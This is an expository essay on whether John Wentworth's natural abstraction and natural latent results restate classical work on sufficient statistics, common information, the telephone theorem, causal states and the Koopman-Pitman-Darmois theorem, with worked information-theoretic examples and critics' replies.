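# Natural abstractions compared with sufficient statistics, the information bottleneck, renormalization and causal abstraction

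## What natural abstractions claim, and the charge that they are not new

The natural abstraction hypothesis is the claim that the world has compact high-level summaries and that a wide range of minds, human and artificial, learn roughly the same ones. John Wentworth, an independent researcher in AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems do what people want), began work on it around 2020. He and David Lorell have since given it a mathematical form called natural latents. Most of this work appeared as posts on the web forum LessWrong, but much of the mathematics resembles academic work in statistics, information theory, physics and causal modelling. How close the resemblance is remains disputed.

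A gear turning inside a machine has something like 10²³ atoms, each with its own position and velocity. Nobody who uses the machine knows any of these, but a few numbers are enough to describe the gear for their purposes: its rotation speed, angle, temperature and mass. Anyone can work out the rotation speed from any small patch of the gear by averaging the velocities of the atoms there and allowing for the patch's distance from the axle. The exact velocity of one atom is partly thermal jitter, which can't be worked out by observing the other side of the gear. According to the natural abstraction hypothesis, minds that have to deal with the gear, whether engineers or neural networks, will settle on variables like the rotation speed.

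In a 2022 interview on the AXRP podcast, *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, Wentworth stated the idea as three claims. Many different minds under selection pressure converge to roughly the same abstractions. These are, for the most part, the abstractions humans use. They mostly come from information that is relevant far away, since very little information about what happens in one small chunk of the universe reaches distant chunks. The host, Daniel Filan, asked which minds he meant, and Wentworth answered that the mathematics did not cover that yet. In the slides for a talk, Wentworth wrote of "a wide range of cognitive architectures", which is not much more specific.

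One of Wentworth's arguments comes from language. A baby learns what "apple" means from one or two examples. By his rough count in the AXRP interview, the baby would need about two to the power of a million labelled examples if it had to find the right rule among all possible ways of sorting one-megabyte images into apples and non-apples. So the baby must already have a short list of things a word could refer to, and its parents must have nearly the same list, or one or two examples would not be enough. This is a good argument about humans, but it supports the claim about minds in general much less, because humans also share a brain design.

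Natural abstractions matter for alignment because, if AI systems form the same concepts as people, researchers can hope to find those concepts inside a network and specify goals in terms of them. Otherwise, a system might predict the world very well using internal variables that people have no words for.

### Two claims under one name

In 2023 Leon Lang, Erik Jenner and Lawrence Chan published a long review of Wentworth's work, part explanation and part criticism, after checking their reading of it with him. They thought people were treating two claims as one. The universality hypothesis is about what different minds learn, and the redundant information hypothesis is a mathematical description of it.

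They broke universality into four subclaims:

- **1a.** Most cognitive systems learn subsets of the same abstractions. One mind may track the gear's speed and another its temperature, but none tracks the thermal motion of one particular atom.
- **1b.** The abstractions form a roughly discrete set. Rotation speed ω and temperature T belong to it. The endless blends ω^α · T^β, one for every choice of α and β, do not.
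- **1c.** General-purpose minds can learn all of them. Someone who has never seen snow lacks the concept, and picks it up from a few examples on first meeting the stuff.
- **1d.** Humans and machine-learning models both belong to the class of minds in question.

On the mathematical side, claim 2a is that every natural abstraction is a function of redundantly encoded information, meaning information that an observer could recover from many different parts of a system. Not every function of redundant information is a natural abstraction, however. A blend of speed and temperature is as redundant as speed and temperature themselves, but claim 1b excludes it. Claim 2b is that particular formal definitions capture this redundancy. Claim 2c is that most of the information in our universe is not redundant. If most of it were, 2a would rule out very little. Claim 2d is that most information is not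 redundant because physical influence is local, and noise and chaos wipe out most details before they travel far.

Both halves have predecessors. Machine-learning researchers had been testing for years whether separately trained networks learn the same features, and philosophers have argued for much longer about natural kinds, categories that correspond to real divisions in the world. But the sharpest complaints about originality concern 2a and 2b, because there a critic can compare two definitions symbol by symbol, which takes a little information theory.

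### Bits, independence and chains

An observable is a variable that an agent's model predicts, such as the state of one patch of the gear. A probability distribution over observables gives a probability to every combination of values they can take. *Two Classical Answers to What Do Two Variables Share* (2026) works through a small example with two bits. X is a fair bit, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and Y is a copy of X that noise flips with probability 0.1. The pairs (0,0) and (1,1) then each have probability 0.45, and (0,1) and (1,0) each have probability 0.05.

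Entropy measures uncertainty in bits:

H(X) = − Σ P(x) log₂ P(x)

A fair bit has an entropy of 1. A bit that comes up one way nine times in ten has an entropy of only 0.469, since a guess about it is usually right. The conditional entropy H(Y | X) is the uncertainty about Y that remains, on average, once X is known. Here it is 0.469 bits, because knowing X leaves Y at nine to one. Mutual information is the drop in uncertainty:

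I(X; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | X) = 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits

Mutual information stays the same when X and Y are exchanged, so we can speak of the information the two bits share, which here is 0.531 bits. Knowing this amount doesn't settle whether any variable holds the shared information and nothing else. Most of the mathematics of natural latents comes from that question.

Two variables are conditionally independent given a third when, once the third is known, neither helps to predict the other:

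P(x, y | λ) = P(x | λ) · P(y | λ)

Equivalently, the conditional mutual information I(X; Y | Λ) is zero. Suppose Z is a second noisy copy of X, made with fresh noise. Y and Z will agree more often than not, but they are independent given X, because only their separate noises remain.

Suppose instead that the copyist makes Z from Y. The three bits then form a Markov chain, X → Y → Z, in which each variable depends on earlier ones only through its immediate predecessor, so anyone who knows Y learns nothing more about Z from X. The two chances of a flip combine to give a 0.18 probability that Z differs from X, and Z carries 0.32 bits of information about X, compared with 0.531 for Y. Information about the starting point never increases along a Markov chain.

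None of these quantities measures how hard the information is to use, a limitation that Lang, Jenner and Chan illustrated with an example from cryptography. A function can scramble a message without losing any information and be easy to compute, yet be impossible to undo with any feasible computation. The scrambled message and the original then have the largest possible mutual information, but someone who has only the scrambled one can do nothing useful with it. Two minds could therefore have the same information about the gear and be unable, in practice, to understand each other. Wentworth accepted the point and replied that he now worked mainly on how abstractions are encoded.

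### Mediation, redundancy and natural latents

A latent variable, or latent, is a variable Λ that is not directly observed but is used in a model to explain the observables X₁, …, Xₙ. For the gear, the observables could be the detailed states of n well-separated patches, and Λ could be the rotation speed together with the other bulk properties.

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, build on two conditions. Mediation is the condition that the observables are independent of one another given the latent:

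P(x₁, …, xₙ | λ) = P(x₁ | λ) · … · P(xₙ | λ)

For two observables, that is I(X₁; X₂ | Λ) = 0. When it holds only roughly, the number of bits by which it fails is the mediation error. (With more observables, the error is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure in bits of how far one distribution is from another, between the true distribution and one that obeys the equation.)

Redundancy is the condition that any single observable is enough to work out the latent. For every j there is a function fⱼ with

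Λ = fⱼ(Xⱼ), or equivalently H(Λ | Xⱼ) = 0

The redundancy error is the number of bits of uncertainty about Λ that remain, in the worst case, after seeing one observable. A latent that satisfies both conditions, exactly or approximately, is a natural latent. Wentworth and Lorell's standard example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium. A thermometer gives the same reading in any part of the container, and once the temperature is known, the molecular details of one region don't help predict those of a distant region.

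Mediation guarantees that the latent includes everything the observables have in common, and redundancy guarantees that it includes nothing else. The two conditions can conflict, as they do for the noisy pair of bits. If Λ = X, mediation holds perfectly, because Y adds no information about X once X is known. But redundancy fails by 0.469 bits, which is how uncertain an observer who sees only Y remains about Λ. If Λ is a constant, redundancy holds perfectly, because Λ can be determined from either bit, but mediation fails, because Λ explains none of the 0.531 bits that X and Y share.

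Redundancy is easier to achieve when each observable contains more data. Three tosses of a coin with an unknown bias have no natural latent, because the bias explains why the tosses resemble one another but no single toss reveals it. In *Natural Latents: The Math*, a 2023 post by Wentworth and Lorell, each observable is a long run of tosses. Alice and Bob each toss the same coin 1,000 times, with every bias equally likely beforehand, and Bob uses his own tosses to guess whether Alice got mostly heads or mostly tails. His remaining uncertainty averages 0.058 bits, nearly all of it from coins whose bias lies within about 0.03 of a half. So "mostly heads" is close to redundant across the two runs. But it is a poor mediator because it doesn't specify how strongly the coin favours heads, so the bias itself has to be the mediator.

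The redundancy condition has changed several times. In the 2023 post, it required that dropping any one observable lose no information about the latent. *Calculating Natural Latents via Resampling* replaced this with a stronger condition, that any one observable be about as informative about the latent as all of them together. The proceedings paper of March 2025 returned to the 2023 condition. The overhauled version published later that year, also called *Natural Latents*, uses the form given above, in which each observable determines the latent. Wentworth and Lorell explained there that allowing the latent some randomness of its own had added an ugly caveat to every result. These changes complicate comparisons, because a classical definition can match one version of redundancy but not another. For instance, with two observables, the 2026 post on two classical answers measures redundancy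 error by I(Λ; X₂ | X₁) and I(Λ; X₁ | X₂), which agree with the entropies above only if the two observables together determine the latent.

Wentworth and Lorell prove that two natural latents over the same observables carry the same information, and that a mind needs natural latents to guarantee that its concepts translate into another mind's. These results are the main reason to care about the definition, so critics must address them as well as the definition.

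### Who says it is old

Lang, Jenner and Chan made three complaints about method: imprecise statements, few experiments, and little engagement with existing work. They supported the last complaint with a survey of neighbouring fields. In machine learning, they singled out the information bottleneck, which compresses one variable while keeping its information about another. They judged one variant quite similar in motivation to Wentworth's search for redundant information. They also listed partial information decomposition, which tries to split the information several variables give about a target into redundant and unique parts, along with work in neuroscience and on the psychology of basic categories.

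They had two practical reasons. A researcher who knows the neighbouring field can use its results and evidence. A reader who already knows that field can also take in new work much faster if its author marks which parts are new and which reframe familiar ideas. The second reason comes from the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt.

Three years later, a series of posts on natural latents for Gaussian variables (those that follow the bell curve) made the charge far more specific. The first post, *Introduction Gaussian Natural Latents* (2026), says that the natural latent conditions "have been exactly characterized by information theory, 50 years ...", and that most of the work in the series was recognising this and translating between framings. The earlier work consists of two measures of what a pair of variables has in common, one by Peter Gács and János Körner from 1973 and one by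 Aaron Wyner from 1975. A commenter on the next post pointed out another related method, correlation explanation, by Greg Ver Steeg and Aram Galstyan, which searches for latents with the smallest mediation error.

The same introduction calls Wentworth's programme promising and its questions important. It also presents the link between Wyner's measure and the trade-off between the two errors as new. So even the bluntest statement of the charge allows for something new beyond the old conditions.

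The reference list of Wentworth and Lorell's 2025 paper does not help their case. Its five entries include nothing on sufficient statistics, common information, the information bottleneck or causal abstraction. One is W. V. O. Quine's 1975 article on rival theories that make identical predictions, the problem the paper addresses. Three are evidence that concepts do converge: a study of interpretable features in language models, a blog post on merging models, and the paper that proposed the "platonic representation hypothesis", on which different networks approach a common representation. The last is Judea Pearl's textbook on causality, cited for its graphical notation. A short reference list is evidence of the authors' reading or citation habits, but only a comparison with earlier theorems can show whether theirs are old.

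### Wentworth's defence

Wentworth answered the 2023 review point by point, including on precision and experiments. He argued that researchers should add formality only when it is the right formality. He had known that his early results, which held in infinite limits, would have to be replaced by finite approximations, but he did not yet know the best way to handle those, so polishing the proofs would have meant polishing the wrong statements. He also warned against taking academia as the standard, because he thought its incentives reward work that is easy to defend, which somewhat hinders finding out what is true. He was trying to get the right pieces quickly.

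The critics conceded much of this. One of them admitted putting things in past papers purely to make them defensible. But the critics still thought more precision would have got Wentworth to true results sooner, and they worried about the opposite failure, where people think about important problems for years without producing anything others can use.

Wentworth's reply is a reasonable defence of rough proofs, but it answers much less of the complaint about prior work. Premature formalism can commit a researcher to the wrong definitions, but reading a paper from 1975 doesn't carry that risk. Prior work has also helped with one open problem. In 2025 Wentworth and Lorell announced a proof that whenever an approximate natural latent with some randomness exists, a deterministic one exists too. An update to *Natural Latents* reports that the proof had a fatal flaw and that the problem is open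 again, and they have offered a $500 bounty for a solution. The Gaussian series claims to settle the question for Gaussian variables, under one particular way of counting how the errors carry over. *Approximate Natural Latents Have Exact Prices* (2026) derives the trade-off curve behind that claim from a published theorem by Sula and Gastpar on a relaxed form of Wyner's measure. The older literature therefore supplied a good part of an answer, though the general problem is still unsolved.

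Wentworth did give a substantive answer to this complaint for one related approach, partial information decomposition. He told the reviewers that it was no use for his purposes because it deals with systems of a few variables, where he did not expect any definition of redundancy to behave well. He wanted a definition for very large systems.

Perhaps one person should produce ideas and sketches while others formalise them, test them and trace their ancestry. Lang, Jenner and Chan accepted that this can work very well, and gave the invention of the transistor as an example, but they objected that someone has to do the follow-up work. Two of Wentworth's main theorems had been public for about a year and a half before the three reviewers themselves wrote out the first full proofs. Tracing the ancestry took longer, and was eventually taken up in the Gaussian series. This slightly supports Wentworth's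 way of working, but it gives more support to the critics' warning that delegation does not happen by itself.

### Same object, same theorem, same question

"This is not new" can mean several things, which call for different evidence. It can mean that an earlier field had already defined the same object, perhaps under another name. We can test this by translating one definition into the other and checking whether anything is left over, or by applying both to a small case like the noisy pair of bits and checking whether the numbers match. It can also mean that the earlier field had proved the same theorem. This is a stronger charge, because two fields can share a definition but prove different things about it, and testing it requires comparing the theorems' assumptions as well as their conclusions. Or it can mean that people were already asking the same question, so even the motivation is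 not new.

Wentworth's earlier definition of redundant information shows how the three can differ. Wentworth starts with the values of many variables, picks one variable at random, and replaces its value with a new one drawn from its distribution given all the others. He repeats this many times. Whatever the final values still reveal about the original ones must have been present in more than one place, because redrawing a variable destroys any information found only there. Lang, Jenner and Chan pointed out that this is essentially Gibbs sampling, which statisticians have long used to draw samples from complicated distributions. The only difference is that Wentworth picks the next variable at random, while the textbook method goes through them in order.

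Statisticians and Wentworth study the same procedure but ask nearly opposite questions about it. Statisticians want it to lose all trace of its starting point as fast as possible, because only then are the samples any good, and the theorems that matter to them bound how long this takes. Wentworth wants to know what information about the starting point survives however long the procedure runs. For the two noisy bits, none does. Each redraw has a one in ten chance of producing a mismatch, and after enough redraws the current values carry no information about the original ones, although the two bits share 0.531 bits of information with each other throughout. Wentworth needed to show that the surviving information includes everything that stays relevant at a distance. Statisticians had no reason to look for this result, and in 2023 it had only a sketch of a proof.

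A commenter on the 2023 post, who described himself as a former scientist, made a similar distinction. He found it "blindingly obvious" that natural latents exist and are essentially unique, since physicists rely on variables like temperature and pressure all the time. But he had not seen the conditions stated in terms of probabilistic graphs before, or a proof of the sense in which such variables are unique.

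For natural latents, the question itself is unusually specific. If two agents make the same predictions about some part of the world, but neither knows how the other's model works inside, under what conditions can one be certain that its own concept is a function of the other's?

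## Sufficient statistics: the telephone theorem and the exponential-family theorem

Statisticians have worked on a related question since the 1920s, because they also want to know when one summary must be a function of another. Suppose somebody tosses a coin 100 times to estimate θ, its probability of heads. Every sequence of results with k heads has the same probability, θᵏ(1 − θ)¹⁰⁰⁻ᵏ. So once we know that 60 tosses came up heads, every possible order of the results is equally likely, whatever θ is. The order therefore doesn't help to estimate θ, and the statistician can discard it and keep only the number of heads.

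A statistic is any function of the data, and a sufficient statistic is one that loses nothing about the parameter. Formally, T is sufficient for θ if the distribution of the data given T(x) is the same for every θ. The statistician Cosma Shalizi traces the history in his online notebook *Sufficient Statistics*. R. A. Fisher seems to have noticed the property in 1920, when he compared two ways of measuring the accuracy of an observation, and he named it in 1922. Jerzy Neyman refined it in the 1930s. His criterion is that T is sufficient when the probability of the data splits into two factors, one of which involves θ but depends on the data only through T:

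P(x | θ) = g(T(x), θ) · h(x)

A sufficient statistic can keep more information than necessary. The full record of tosses is sufficient, and so is the pair "heads in the first 50 tosses, heads in the last 50", but the total number of heads is enough. In 1950 Erich Lehmann and Henry Scheffé described how to find a minimal sufficient statistic, which is a function of every other sufficient statistic. They put two data sets in the same group whenever the ratio of their probabilities doesn't depend on θ. For sequences with k and k′ heads the ratio is (θ/(1 − θ))ᵏ⁻ᵏ′, which is constant only if k = k′, so each group contains the sequences with the same total. Any two minimal sufficient statistics are functions of each other. Two statisticians who share a model and discard everything they can therefore keep the same information, even if one counts heads and the other counts tails.

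### Summaries for prediction

The target needn't be a parameter. For two variables X and Y, a function f(X) is sufficient for predicting Y if

P(Y | X) = P(Y | f(X)), or equivalently I(f(X); Y) = I(X; Y)

The minimal sufficient statistic of X for Y maps each value x to the distribution P(Y | X = x), so two values of X are grouped together exactly when they lead to the same predictions about Y. Wentworth calls this the Minimal Map Theorem and uses it constantly, but it is the standard construction. *Trimming the Independent Fat* (James, Mahoney and Crutchfield, 2022) defines the minimal sufficient statistic as the one with the lowest entropy and builds it in the same way. It also proves that we can reduce both variables at once, and that the minimal summary of X about Y and the minimal summary of Y about X share exactly I(X; Y) bits.

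The minimal summary of X can be much larger than the information it carries about Y. In the noisy pair of bits, the two values of X lead to different predictions about Y, so the minimal summary is X itself, a full bit, although X and Y share only 0.531 bits. If Y differed from X 49% of the time instead of 10%, they would share about 0.0003 bits, and the minimal summary would still be a full bit. Exact sufficiency requires the summary to keep every distinction that changes the prediction, however slightly, which is a problem for the telephone theorem.

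### The telephone theorem

In 2021 Wentworth applied sufficiency to the physical world, by analogy with the children's game of telephone, in which players whisper a message down a line. When someone measures a toaster's temperature from across the kitchen, the toaster's influence has to pass through successive layers of air. Each layer that completely surrounds the toaster is a Markov blanket, which means that, given the layer's state, what is inside it is independent of what is outside. Nested blankets form a Markov chain X₀ → X₁ → X₂ → …, with the toaster at the start. The layers can also be moments in time, such as successive snapshots of all the molecules in a box of gas.

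Let fₜ(Xₜ) = P(X₀ | Xₜ), the distribution of the starting variable X₀ given only layer t. This distribution is the minimal sufficient statistic of Xₜ for predicting X₀. By the telephone theorem, the information I(X₀; Xₜ) falls towards a limit as t increases, and fₜ(Xₜ) also converges.

The proof is short. Information about the start never increases along a Markov chain and can't fall below zero, so if it is finite to begin with, it converges. Now take a later layer s. By the chain rule for mutual information, the loss between t and s equals what Xₜ could still add for someone who already knew Xₛ:

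I(X₀; Xₜ) − I(X₀; Xₛ) = I(X₀; Xₜ | Xₛ)

Someone who knows Xₜ learns nothing more about the start from Xₛ. The right-hand side is therefore the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two observers' beliefs:

I(X₀; Xₜ | Xₛ) = E[ D( P(X₀ | Xₜ) ‖ P(X₀ | Xₛ) ) ]

As t and s grow, the left-hand side goes to zero because the sequence converges. So the average divergence also goes to zero, and observers at distant layers come to hold nearly the same beliefs about the start.

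If no information is lost between two layers, the divergence is zero and the two beliefs are equal with probability one. Leon Lang wrote out this case for finite variables in a note, *Making the Telephone Theorem and Its Proof Precise*, before he and his co-authors proved the general version. Wentworth calls the equality fₜ(Xₜ) = fₜ₊₁(Xₜ₊₁) a deterministic constraint, which means that the same quantity can be computed from either of two neighbouring layers alone. For the gas, such quantities include the energy, the number of molecules and the volume.

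Every step here is in the textbooks, and so, in effect, is the whole theorem. Because the chain is Markov, predicting X₀ from Xₜ is the same as predicting X₀ from Xₜ and all later variables. As t increases, the predictions use less and less information, and Lévy's downward theorem guarantees that such a sequence of predictions converges with probability one. In the appendix to their review, *[Appendix] Natural Abstractions*, Lang, Jenner and Chan proved convergence in probability, which is slightly weaker, and were unsure whether convergence with probability one held.

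Wentworth adds the choice of chain and an interpretation. He takes the layers from a causal model of the world and proposes that most human concepts are summaries of the information preserved along the chain. One reader's comment on the post, headed *Uncharitable Summary*, called the mathematics "pretty tautological", though interesting. That seems a fair description of the mathematics. The proposal about concepts isn't tautological, but the theorem doesn't provide evidence for it.

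Another reader objected that people often recover lost information. If you mishear a remark, for example, you can ask the speaker about it a week later. But the speaker remembered the remark all week, so the information was never lost. A layer that leaves out the speaker's memory isn't a Markov blanket, which shows how much a layer has to include. Information that is lost along a genuine Markov chain doesn't come back.

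Wentworth himself gave the main exception to his slogan that information not perfectly conserved is completely lost. In his example, someone cuts two pieces of string to match the length of a first piece, with an independent error of standard deviation σ in each, and throws the first piece away. They then cut two copies of each of those, and so on. The average length in each generation is a good estimate of the average in the one before, and the estimate gets better as the number of strings doubles. The accumulated error in the average has variance σ²/2 after one generation, 3σ²/4 after two and 7σ²/8 after three, and it never exceeds σ². The average therefore remains a noisy measurement of the original length forever, although the averages of two successive generations are never exactly equal. Lang, Jenner and Chan thought many people missed this exception, particularly those who knew the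 theorem only from summaries.

### Does the theorem explain small summaries?

Wentworth has cited the theorem as a reason to expect distant parts of a large system to interact only through a "relatively low-dimensional summary". This would be an important result, because the compactness of such summaries is half of the natural abstraction hypothesis. A chain with two bits is enough to test this claim.

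Suppose the state consists of two fair bits, A and B, where A never changes and B flips with probability 0.1 at each step. After t steps, B matches its starting value with probability (1 + 0.8ᵗ)/2, and the state's information about its starting value is one bit from A plus whatever remains in B.

| Steps | Information about the start (bits) | Chance that B matches its starting value | Entropy of the exact minimal statistic (bits) |
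|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.531 | 0.900 | 2 |
| 5 | 1.079 | 0.664 | 2 |
| 10 | 1.008 | 0.554 | 2 |
| Limit | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |

The information behaves as the theorem requires, and by step 10 B carries almost no information about its starting value. But an observer who sees B = 1 at step 10 still assigns a 55.4% probability to B having started as 1, while an observer who sees B = 0 assigns 44.6%. Because these beliefs differ, the exact minimal statistic has to keep both bits at every finite step, and it drops to one bit only in the limit.

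We could drop B early by accepting a small loss. At step 10 this costs 0.008 bits, and at step 5 it costs 0.079. Somebody then has to decide how much loss is acceptable, which the theorem leaves open. (The information bottleneck makes that trade-off explicit.)

Even in the limit, the summary may be large. If A were a million conserved bits, the theorem would still hold, with a summary of a million bits. If nothing ever changed, the summary would be as large as the world. Lang, Jenner and Chan object in the appendix that the theorem implies nothing about the size of the summary and applies even to chains that preserve all their information. Classical mechanics is such a chain, since the exact positions and velocities of a gas's molecules at one moment determine those at every other. We can describe the gas with a few numbers because nobody can measure the molecules precisely enough, and chaos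 magnifies the tiniest error. These facts about physics and observers have to be added to the theorem as assumptions.

Conversely, the limit can discard too much. The rotation speed of a gear matters to somebody a few feet away, but noise wipes out information about it long before that information reaches another galaxy. Like B, the speed is worth tracking for a while. Most everyday concepts are probably like this too, so a theorem about infinite distance covers few of them.

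Part of the argument still holds at finite distances. The losses along the chain can't add up to more than the initial information. If the first layer carries ten bits, at most 100 steps can lose more than a tenth of a bit each, and all the others lose very little. Lang, Jenner and Chan sketched a result of Wentworth's that uses the same counting without a chain. Take a target Y and many variables that carry information about it, and keep removing the variable whose removal loses the most information about Y. Since the total loss is limited, the losses must soon become small, and then removing any one of the remaining variables loses little. The hope is that interesting abstractions are found where the losses stay small. But the losses could also be small because no information about Y remains, so the result doesn't show that there are interesting abstractions to find.

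### Causal states

Physicists had already built a theory of predictive summaries, called computational mechanics, that covers more of this subject than Fisher's does. Crutchfield and Young began it in 1989. Its practitioners take a process that produces symbols over time and group together all the pasts that lead to the same distribution over futures. Each group is called a causal state. James and colleagues note that the causal state is the minimal sufficient statistic of the past for predicting the future. Grouping futures by their distribution over pasts likewise gives the smallest summary of the future for reconstructing the past.

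Consider a process in which 1s come only in blocks of even length. After an even number of 1s since the last 0, the next symbol is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and after an odd number it is always 1. To predict as well as possible, an observer may need to look arbitrarily far back, because the next symbol depends on where the current run of 1s began. But the observer only has to remember whether the number of 1s since the last 0 is even or odd, so the process has two causal states. It spends two thirds of its time in the even state and one third in the odd state, which gives the state an entropy of 0.918 bits.

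In 2001 Shalizi and Crutchfield proved that causal states are unique up to relabelling. Any observer who predicts a process optimally must have an internal state from which the causal state can be computed, and an observer who also uses as little memory as possible has only the causal states. This is much closer to the natural abstraction hypothesis than anything in the telephone theorem, because it gives conditions under which two separately built predictors must share their internal variables. Both must predict the entire future as well as anyone could from the past, and both must store nothing superfluous. These conditions are demanding, and brains and neural networks meet neither of them.

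Causal states also differ from natural latents. Every process has causal states, because they only have to be computable from the past. Natural latents are rarer because they have to be computable from both the past and the future. In the even-block process, the causal state is a natural latent. It makes the past and future independent of each other (mediation), and it can also be computed from the future alone, by counting the 1s before the next 0 (redundancy). In a second process, a 1 is always followed by a 0, and a fair coin decides the symbol after a 0. The causal state is the last symbol. It has the same entropy as before, 0.918 bits, and mediation still holds, but a future that begins with 0 is compatible with either state. The past and future share only 0.252 bits, so most of the information in the state can't be recovered from the future, and no exact natural latent exists.

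Shalizi later extended the construction to systems spread out in space. To predict everything a given point can influence, he summarises everything that could have influenced it. This gives a local summary at every place and time, and it relies on influence travelling at a limited speed. Wentworth's layers of air rely on the same physical idea, so Shalizi's local summaries are probably the nearest precedent in the sufficiency literature for the kind of object Wentworth wanted.

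### The Koopman–Pitman–Darmois theorem

None of these results limits the size of a summary. In the mid-1930s, Bernard Koopman, E. J. G. Pitman and Georges Darmois independently found a theorem about when a sufficient statistic can keep a fixed number of components as the sample grows.

For the coin, one number is enough whether there are ten tosses or a million. For measurements that follow a bell curve with unknown mean and variance, two numbers, the sum of the values and the sum of their squares, are enough. A Cauchy distribution looks like a bell curve with much heavier tails. If the measurements follow a Cauchy distribution and only its centre is unknown, the minimal sufficient statistic is the full list of values in order of size, which grows with every new measurement.

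According to the theorem, for independent draws from a single distribution, a summary of fixed dimension exists only if the distribution belongs to an exponential family, which means that it has the form

P(x | θ) = (1/Z(θ)) · h(x) · exp( u(θ) · g(x) )

Here g(x) is a short list of features, u(θ) is a list of weights of the same length, and Z(θ) makes the probabilities add up to one. The sufficient statistic is the sum of g(x) over the sample. A coin flip fits this form with g(x) = x and u(θ) = log(θ/(1 − θ)). These families include many of the best-known distributions (Dudley, 2013, *Exponential families*, lecture notes).

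One condition of the theorem is that the range of possible values must not depend on the parameter. Wentworth left this out when he wrote about the theorem in 2021, and a commenter on *Generalizing Koopman-Pitman-Darmois* pointed it out. If the draws are uniform between 0 and an unknown θ, for example, the largest draw is a sufficient statistic by itself, although this isn't an exponential family. Another commenter asked what "dimension" could mean when you can pack any list of numbers into a single number, for example by interleaving their digits. Wentworth replied that he was assuming smooth functions, which rules out such tricks.

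Cook (2020), in *Sufficient statistic paradox*, describes a puzzle that the statistician Persi Diaconis raised about the exponential-family theorem: exponential families are a narrow class, and modern statistics uses far richer ones. The theorem therefore gives no general reason to expect small summaries. It describes what the distribution must look like when small exact summaries exist.

### Wentworth's generalisation

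The original theorem needs independent draws from one distribution, and the parts of a physical system are neither independent nor identical. Wentworth's *Generalizing Koopman-Pitman-Darmois* relaxes both requirements. His proof starts from a reference value θ₀ and the logarithm of a probability ratio, which for independent observables is a sum with one term for each:

log [P(x | θ) / P(x | θ₀)] = Σᵢ log [P(xᵢ | θ) / P(xᵢ | θ₀)]

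Each term is a function of θ whose shape depends on xᵢ. If a summary of D numbers determines the sum of these functions, then small changes in the observables can move the sum in at most D independent directions. We can choose up to D observables that together account for all of these directions, and hold them fixed. Whatever values the other observables take, they can then add only linear combinations of the same D functions, which gives the exponential form. The observables held fixed are exceptions and can have any distribution. Wentworth's companion post, *The Additive Summary Equation*, gives the general result about such sums.

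If the observables are independent, there are at most D exceptions. If they also all have the same distribution, any exception could be swapped with an ordinary observable, so there are no exceptions when there are more than D observables. Wentworth notes that this result is stronger than the usual version, which concerns an infinite stream of data.

The most general version covers variables that influence one another through a sparse network. Exceptions then occur in groups of neighbouring variables, because each term involves a variable together with its direct causes. If no variable has more than k others in its Markov blanket, a summary of D numbers allows fewer than k²D exceptions. Wentworth puts k at 6 for a circuit built from simple logic gates, so a summary of ten numbers would allow fewer than 360 exceptions, or less than 0.04% of a system of a million variables. He concluded that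 most abstractions should have roughly the exponential form. If so, a program that searches for abstractions could represent each one by a few features and weights instead of an entire probability distribution.

Statisticians had worked with dependent data long before this. For a Markov chain with unknown transition probabilities, the number of times each transition occurs, together with the starting state, is a sufficient statistic, and the distribution has the exponential form. In the standard model of a magnet, the number of pairs of neighbouring atoms that point the same way is a sufficient statistic for the temperature. In these examples, the small summary follows from the form of the distribution. Wentworth's theorem instead derives the form from the summary, as Benoit Mandelbrot had already done in 1962. According to Shalizi's notebook, Mandelbrot derived the standard distribution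 of statistical mechanics from the requirement that sufficient statistics have finite dimension, with quantities such as energy as the statistics. Evgenii Dynkin and Steffen Lauritzen later developed general theories that start from the sufficient statistics and work out which models fit them. The bound on exceptions in a sparse network does seem to be Wentworth's own, and Lang, Jenner and Chan later proved it carefully and extended it to networks without arrows.

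Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made the most damaging objection to using the theorem this way. He said Wentworth had been conflating Θ, the information that makes distant parts of the world independent, with G, a summary of local data that contains all the data's information about Θ. Wentworth had reasons to think that Θ is often small, but the theorem assumes that G is small. Soares thought this came close to assuming the conclusion, because he wanted to know why such small summaries exist so often. Wentworth agreed that this was a large gap and that he had kept forgetting the distinction.

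The Cauchy distribution shows this gap, since Θ is a single number, the centre, but the exact G is the whole sorted list of data. Wentworth's view still has some support. In the 1950s Lucien Le Cam showed that in well-behaved families a good estimate of the parameter becomes nearly sufficient as the sample grows. With a million Cauchy measurements, a good estimate of the centre keeps almost all the information in the data about the centre. So a small Θ often does lead to a small approximate G when there is plenty of data about Θ. This argument requires approximation, many observations and smooth distributions, and it doesn't follow from the exact theorem.

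*KPD is a weak obstruction*, a LessWrong post that draws on the physicist E. T. Jaynes, tries to get around the theorem in a different way but makes the same assumption. It argues that agents can have compact summaries without independent data, provided that the order of the data doesn't affect their conclusions. An agent can then replace n numbers with the sum of the values, the sum of their squares, the sum of their cubes and so on, but it takes about n such sums to preserve everything. To get any real compression, the post assumes that only the first few sums matter.

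Wentworth also hoped to connect the exponential form to redundancy, using the resampling procedure from his earlier definition of redundant information. The original state would be the parameter, the state after endless resampling would be the data, and the information that survives would be the small summary. The theorem would apply only if the resampled state, given the original one, followed the same sparse network as the system itself. In 2022 Wentworth thought he had proved this, but the proof was wrong. He later told Lang, Jenner and Chan that he thought the statement itself was 80% likely to be false. The definition of natural latents doesn't rely on that statement.

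### What different observers need

All these theorems assume that the probability model and the target are fixed before anyone looks for a summary. The natural abstraction hypothesis is about minds that might choose different models and targets.

Whether a statistic is sufficient depends on the model. Someone who believes that a coin has a fixed bias needs only the total number of heads, but someone who suspects that the bias drifts as the coin wears also needs the order of the flips. Jaynes warned that changing the prior can change which aspects of the data are irrelevant, and that people who don't expect this may think they have found a paradox.

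Observers with the same model and the same target can still need different summaries if their goals differ. Sevetlidis (2026), in *Bayes-Sufficient Representations in Supervised Learning*, gives an example with two inputs, for which the probability that Y = 1 is 0.55 and 0.95. A system that only has to guess the more likely value of Y can treat the two inputs as the same, because the best guess is 1 for both, but a system that has to report accurate probabilities must distinguish them. Sevetlidis proves that when there is a single best action for each input, the smallest adequate summary groups together the inputs that call for the same action. For squared error, that summary is the conditional mean of Y, and for the logarithmic score it is the entire distribution P(Y | X).

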